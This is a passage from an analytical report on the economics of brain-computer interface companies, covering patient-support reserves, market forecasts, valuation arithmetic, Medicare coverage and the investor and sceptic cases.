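Sandberg's *Your eyes will be discontinued* compares the Argus II case to consumer gadgets that stop working when their makers drop support, and asks what companies owe people whose devices have become part of them. One answer is to require companies to set money aside. If Second Sight had put 5% of its US price into a fund for each of 350 implants, the fund would have held about $2.6 million. That would not have paid for new software, but it could have kept a few specialists and a stock of spare parts available for a couple of years. The fund would have to be out of reach of the company's creditors, who would otherwise take it when users needed it most.

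Shared technical standards could make support cheaper. If implants used common connectors and published data formats, another company could build a replacement for a broken processor. Apple's BCI protocol standardises how a device sends commands to a phone, but not how the implant communicates with its own receiver. Standards would have helped Perk, but not Campbell, whose implant had failed.

BCI companies could share the cost through insurance that paid for implant removal or continued care if one of them closed. But insurers have few past cases to base a price on, and many companies could fail at once if investors became less enthusiastic about BCIs.

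Regulators or ethics committees could require any of these arrangements before a trial starts. That would stop companies from saving money by leaving patients unprotected. The main objection is that the requirement could make small trials unaffordable, particularly at universities. Fewer trials would mean fewer chances for people who have no other treatment.

If sponsors had to reserve $200,000 per participant, the cost relative to their funding would vary widely. For Orion's six participants, the reserve would be $1.2 million, or 19% of the planned NIH grant. For 30 Neuralink participants, it would be $6 million, less than 1% of what the company raised in 2025. A flat amount per participant might also be too low for the smallest trials, because a trial with one user needs an engineer who understands the device almost as much as a trial with 30 does.

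It would therefore make sense to require full reserves from well-funded companies and let public funders cover them for academic trials. Any sponsor could afford to give the hospital its MRI instructions, which were all Doerr's doctors needed, and its technical documents before the first operation. It could also promise to warn participants if money was running low.

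## What the companies have in common: patients, prices and who would pay

Investors and governments have supplied nearly all the money behind BCI companies so far. The companies will need regular sales to support their users for life. The table shows how close the main companies were to regular sales in early December 2026.

| Company | Position of the sensor | People implanted | Regulatory stage | First use | Source of revenue |
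|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | Threads inside the cortex | More than 30 | US pivotal trial recruiting | Moving a cursor | No sales yet |
| Paradromics | Inside the cortex | 1 long-term | US early feasibility study | Speech | No sales; some federal money |
| Precision Neuroscience | Film on the brain's surface | Almost 100, all temporarily | US clearance for up to 30 days | Brain mapping around surgery | Could sell the 30-day film to hospitals |
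| Synchron | Stent in a vein | 10 | Preparing a US pivotal trial | Single commands to a phone or computer | No sales yet |
| Merge Labs | Ultrasound, exact position not announced | None reported | No published human data | Not announced | No sales yet |
| Science | Chip under the retina, which does not record | At least 43 in trials, plus first customers | CE mark; US application filed | Reading with advanced AMD | PRIMA sales in Germany |
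| Neuracle | On the dura | 8 customers, plus trial patients | Approved in China | Grasping with a powered glove | Mostly non-surgical equipment; 13 implants sold |
| BrainCo | On the scalp or limb | None | Products on sale | Bionic hands, attention training | Product sales |

Of these companies, only Science and Neuracle have sold implants for long-term use, and neither device has to read much from the brain. Neuralink has the highest valuation but nothing on sale, so its investors are paying entirely for expected future sales.

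### Where the $400 billion forecast comes from

Alexander wrote in June 2026 that the US market for BCIs could reach $400 billion. The figure comes from an October 2024 report by the investment bank Morgan Stanley. Kallum Titchmarsh, an analyst at the bank, explained it that month in its podcast *Mind Meets Machine in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024).

The $400 billion is a "total addressable market", the amount companies would take in if every American who might be eligible bought one implant. Titchmarsh counted at least 2.8 million people who could be eligible early on, including those with severely impaired arms and some with epilepsy or depression. Another 6.8 million could follow as the technology improved. Wallstreetcn's *Morgan Stanley's Heavyweight Report* (2024) puts the early market at $80 billion and the later one at $320 billion. Across all 9.6 million people, the average price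 works out to about $42,000 per implant.

Many of these people don't need an implant to control a cursor. According to Wallstreetcn, the later group includes 4.5 million people with depression and 1.1 million with epilepsy, together more than half of the people in the forecast. Morgan Stanley expects them to use "preventive" BCIs, which would stop a seizure or depressive episode before it starts. The implants that Neuralink, Synchron and Paradromics are testing are instead meant to restore movement or speech.

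The bank expected companies to earn far less than the headline figure of $400 billion. It forecast slightly more than $12 billion between 2030 and 2045, from implants in just under 270,000 people, or 2.8% of those eligible. Yearly sales would pass $500 million in 2036 and reach $1 billion by 2041, 17 years after the report.

Forecasts of yearly sales can mislead too if they mix different products. Everbright Securities estimated the world BCI market at $2.9 billion in 2025 and forecast $6 billion for 2030, in a note that the Chinese financial site JRJ published in *Neuralink's valuation breaks $42 billion* (2026). None of the implants in the table was on general sale in 2025, so nearly all of the $2.9 billion must have come from headsets, rehabilitation equipment and similar devices.

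Neuralink's targets are much higher than Morgan Stanley's forecasts. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report on investor documents, wrote that the company expected approval for Telepathy by 2029, with 2,000 operations a year and $100 million in revenue. By 2031 it aimed for 20,000 operations a year and at least $1 billion in revenue, a level Morgan Stanley expected the whole US market to reach ten years later.

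The timetable already looks too short. In *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a US congressional commission, estimates that the FDA takes 12 to 18 months to review a new high-risk BCI. If LINK follows every participant for two years, approval is unlikely before 2030. Neuralink also planned to run five large clinics. If they performed all 20,000 operations, each would need to do about 16 every working day.

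### How many implants a valuation requires

A simple calculation links a company's valuation to the number of implants it must sell. Investors often value medical device companies at a multiple of their yearly sales, so:

implants per year = valuation ÷ (price per implant × multiple of sales)

This illustration, which is not a forecast, assumes that an implant costs $60,000, roughly the price of NEO in China, and that investors value a company at six times its yearly sales. Each implant sold per year then supports $360,000 of valuation. A company valued at $3.5 billion would need to sell about 9,700 implants a year, and one valued at $42 billion would need to sell about 117,000.

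The table varies the price. Neuralink assumed a "conservative reimbursement" of $50,000 per operation in its investor documents, according to Medical Device Network. The $150,000 figure comes from Michael Mager, Precision's chief executive, who told Rao (2025) in *Neurotech Insider #2* that Medicare, the US public insurer, had paid that much for Second Sight's retinal implant in 2016. The last column uses Mager's valuation of fast-growing device companies at about ten times sales.

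| Company and valuation | $50,000, six times sales | $60,000, six times sales | $150,000, six times sales | $150,000, ten times sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, $1.03 billion | 3,400 | 2,900 | 1,100 | 690 |
| Science, $3.5 billion | 11,700 | 9,700 | 3,900 | 2,300 |
| Neuralink, $9 billion (2025 round) | 30,000 | 25,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Neuralink, $42 billion (2026 share trades) | 140,000 | 117,000 | 47,000 | 28,000 |

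Yahoo Finance's *Inside a $400 billion bet on the brain-computer interface revolution* gives patient numbers for the conditions that BCIs might treat first. About 30,000 people have ALS, 300,000 have a spinal cord injury and 900,000 have had a stroke. Neuralink counts 180,000 Americans with quadriplegia, which results from injuries high in the spine. At 117,000 implants a year, Neuralink would run out of existing patients with ALS or quadriplegia in less than two years, even if all of them agreed to brain surgery. Many stroke patients can still speak or use one hand, so they would add less to the market than their larger number might suggest.

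Precision's valuation is much easier to justify because the company would need to reach fewer than 1% of its 315,000 potential US patients each year, at $60,000 per patient.

Science has different patients from the other companies, and the US exemption it has applied for covers only conditions that affect no more than 8,000 people a year. That is fewer than the 9,700 implants it would need to sell at $60,000 each. It could make up the difference by selling in Europe, charging more, or winning ordinary approval for a larger group of patients.

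Selling this many devices would only return investors' money, and doubling it would require selling twice as many. The calculations also assume that the device reaches the market. If a company has only a 50% chance of that, success has to be worth twice as much to make up for the risk. NSCEB cites a 5.9% chance of FDA approval for new neurological treatments entering human trials, but its source is a study of drugs, so the figure is a poor guide to implants.

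### Who would pay in the United States

Most patients could not afford an implant at these prices without insurance. Medicare covers people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, but it has no active coverage for implantable BCIs, according to NSCEB. Private insurers often use Medicare's decisions as a guide. In March 2026 Lee Fleisher, formerly chief medical officer of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, called for the FDA and CMS to align their approval and coverage standards (Webb 2026, *Former CMS Top Official Says Brain-Computer Interface Development Outpaces CMS Coverage*).

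The FDA asks whether a device is reasonably safe and effective, while CMS asks whether it is "reasonable and necessary" for treating a patient. CMS officials illustrated the difference for a 2024 report on BCIs by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. A company might satisfy the FDA by showing that patients can move their fingers, but CMS would want to see that they could use those fingers to feed themselves. A record in bits per second will therefore count for little with Medicare unless the company also shows what the device lets people do, such as keep a job or manage for part of the day without a carer.

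Medicare pays for some brain implants. It covers NeuroPace's epilepsy neurostimulator and raised surgeons' fees for implanting one by about 43%, or $530, for 2026, according to *Medicare boosts reimbursement for NeuroPace's epilepsy treatment system* (2025). But an FDA-approved device can struggle without coverage. Neurotech Reports' *CMS Giveth and CMS Taketh Away* (2021) describes a nerve stimulator for depression that the FDA approved but CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, refused to cover. The product languished, and its maker needed many years to get CMS to reconsider.

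Even with coverage, the price may disappoint investors. From 2026 Medicare pays hospitals about $45,000 for implanting a nerve stimulator that treats sleep apnoea, according to Neurotech Reports' *HGNS Vendors Celebrate New CMS Reimbursement Rule* (2025). That is less than a third of the $150,000 precedent set by Second Sight. A BCI is more complex and serves people with greater needs, but even the higher price did not make Second Sight profitable.

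In August 2026 CMS proposed a faster route to coverage called RAPID. According to *Section-by-Section Summary of CMS Notice with Comment Period*, the agency would propose national coverage on the day the FDA authorised a device and, for the highest-risk class, finalise it about 90 days later. NSCEB says the gap between authorisation and coverage is now about a year, and wants RAPID to include BCIs explicitly.

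RAPID may come too late for the current leaders. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that RAPID would mainly accept devices with the FDA's breakthrough designation whose makers had not yet applied to test them in people. Neuralink and Synchron passed that stage years ago with their first devices. Taking part would not guarantee coverage, though CMS could pay for a device while its maker filled gaps in the evidence.

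Another proposal would make extra hospital payments for breakthrough devices harder to get. In April 2026 CMS proposed to end a rule that lets these devices qualify without proof of substantial clinical improvement, according to Ropes & Gray's *CMS and FDA propose major changes for breakthrough devices* (2026).

Private insurers have already assessed one BCI, IpsiHand. It needs no surgery. It reads signals from the scalp and moves a stroke patient's weak hand during exercises. In a trial, researchers randomly assigned 85 people to 12 weeks of IpsiHand or exercises at home. The IpsiHand group improved by an estimated 6.0 points on a standard scale of arm movement, and the exercise group by 1.5.

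In *Brain Computer Interface Rehabilitation Devices*, a policy published on 1 October 2026, the insurer Anthem classed IpsiHand and similar devices as "investigational and not medically necessary". In the trial, 17 of the 42 people in the exercise group dropped out because they were unhappy with their assignment, and a more cautious analysis reduced the difference between the groups from 4.5 points to 2.5. Most other measures, including grip strength, showed no significant difference, and nobody checked whether the gains lasted after treatment.

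An insurer using Anthem's standards could easily reject PRIMA and NEO because their reported results lack a control group. It may accept speech implants more readily, because exercise would not plausibly explain why a person with advanced ALS began to talk at 50 words a minute.

### Europe's financing gap

In Europe, a company has to persuade many national health systems, rather than one large public insurer, to pay. Frank Desiere, who runs the German implant maker CorTec, told Peel and his co-authors that Europe also has a shortage of late-stage funding and capital for expansion. He praised Europe's engineering, precision manufacturing and neuroscientists, but said it lacked a regulator that advises manufacturers as the FDA does. CorTec chose two American sites, the University of Washington and the Mayo Clinic, for its first clinical trials.

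Desiere would benefit from easier funding and regulation, but PRIMA's history supports what he says about capital. Its Paris developer failed, and its American buyer raised $630 million in 2026. The history gives less support to his complaint about regulation, because PRIMA could be sold in Europe before the United States.

### A few large rounds and fewer public grants

Capital is unevenly spread in the United States as well. BCI companies received 76% of the money invested in neurotechnology over about two years but made only 36% of the deals, according to Rice's (2026) Neurotech Reports article, *Funding Outlook for Neurotech Startups Moves to Extremes*. Neuralink's 2025 round accounts for 32% of the $2.06 billion BCI total, and the rounds of BrainCo, Merge Labs, Science and Synchron bring the share to 79%.

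Rice also calculates that rounds below $50 million made up just over 10% of BCI funding. That figure is less reliable, because her examples of small rounds include $102 million for Precision and $55 million for Axoft, but the shares of the five largest rounds do add up. The surge shows that investors have strong confidence in a handful of companies, and a young company with a promising prototype may have received little of the money.

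Such companies have often relied on public grants, which are shrinking. The NIH awarded 5,564 fewer grants in the 2025 fiscal year than in 2024, and Rice expects a further fall of about 970 in 2026 if the trend holds. The agency is also paying for more multi-year grants upfront, which leaves less for new projects. In the first half of fiscal 2026, it committed $402 million to 601 such grants, more than four times as many as in the same period two years earlier. The BRAIN Initiative, the main US government programme for neurotechnology research, has lost about half its NIH funding in three years, according to NSCEB, and its legal authorisation expires in 2027.

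Private money is a poor substitute for these grants, because investors want a product they can sell. The effects of the cuts may take years to appear, because today's implants draw on research the government funded long ago.

### The investors' best case

In his interview with Rao, Mager gave an optimistic view of the market for treating paralysis alone. He estimated that 400,000 Americans cannot use their arms and hands, with 30,000 new cases a year. Judging by cochlear implants and deep brain stimulators, he expected newly paralysed people to be the most willing to have surgery, and estimated about 18,000 operations a year across the industry. At $150,000 each, annual sales would be $2.7 billion. Valued at ten times sales, the industry would be worth roughly $25 billion to $30 billion, which he expected two or three companies to share.

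Mager's sales figure is nearly three times the $1 billion Morgan Stanley expected for 2041, but he assumes only 18,000 operations. The bank's forecast would take about 22,000 at its implied price of about $45,000. The two disagree mainly about price and timing, so Medicare's decision on payment could matter more than any improvement in the electrodes. Even Mager's sales estimate for the entire industry is well below $42 billion, the highest reported valuation for Neuralink alone.

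Neuralink's investors therefore need wider uses for its implants. In company documents, Neuralink forecasts 10,000 Blindsight operations a year and $500 million in revenue from them. About 2.5 million people have severe depression that resists treatment, according to Yahoo Finance. If 1% of them chose an implant each year, there would be 25,000 operations a year, though no company in the table has shown that its implant relieves depression. Morgan Stanley's figures also include only one implant per person, so replacements and paid software upgrades would add to sales.

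Simpler surgery could increase demand. NSCEB notes that only selected hospitals can perform most current operations. Many more could perform Synchron's catheter procedure, and Neuralink hopes its robot will let it operate on many patients. Better decoders would make the implants more useful without new hardware. In a July 2026 video, Neuralink showed a participant using an implant to drive an electric wheelchair and adjust its seat, according to TMTPost's *Behind the $42 billion valuation* (2026). Independent movement is the sort of practical benefit that CMS looks for, although the video does not show that users can steer safely on a busy street.

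Benjamin Rapoport of Precision told Yahoo Finance that independence is worth a year or two of salary to a young person with perhaps 35 working years ahead. That is a good argument for society to pay a six-figure price, but a weaker one for an insurer to pay it, because the wages would go to the patient.

### The sceptics' best case

Sceptics can argue that these patient numbers overstate how many people need an implant. Many people with spinal injuries can speak, so they can already control a phone by voice. Many people with ALS can use an eye tracker for years, and T15's implant clearly outperformed an eye tracker only on small targets. The people with the most to gain have lost their voice and can no longer rely on their eyes, and they are a much smaller group than everyone with paralysis.

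These alternatives are improving too. A language model that predicts the next word helps people who type with their eyes much as it helps people with implants. Gao Xiaorong, who has studied BCIs at Tsinghua University for more than 20 years, told Huang that non-invasive devices could take 80% of the BCI market. He compared them to cosmetics, which outsell cosmetic procedures by about the same margin. The analogy is loose, because make-up and surgery can both improve someone's appearance, while no headset yet matches an implant for speech.

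Implants may also wear out too soon. NSCEB says many fail after the first year, often because the signal degrades or a mechanical fault shortens the battery's life. That sounds too pessimistic for the best current devices, such as T15's arrays, which still worked well after 19 months. But an insurer that pays $150,000 will probably expect many years of use.

If implants wear out quickly, that would also undermine companies' hopes of selling replacements. The Government Accountability Office warns that scarring might prevent surgeons from replacing a worn-out implant, or make the next one work less well. Some people who took part in earlier trials may be ineligible for new trials because the first implant changed the surface of their brain. Patients who know this may prefer to keep using an eye tracker and wait for a better implant, which would delay sales when the first companies to reach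 the market need them most.
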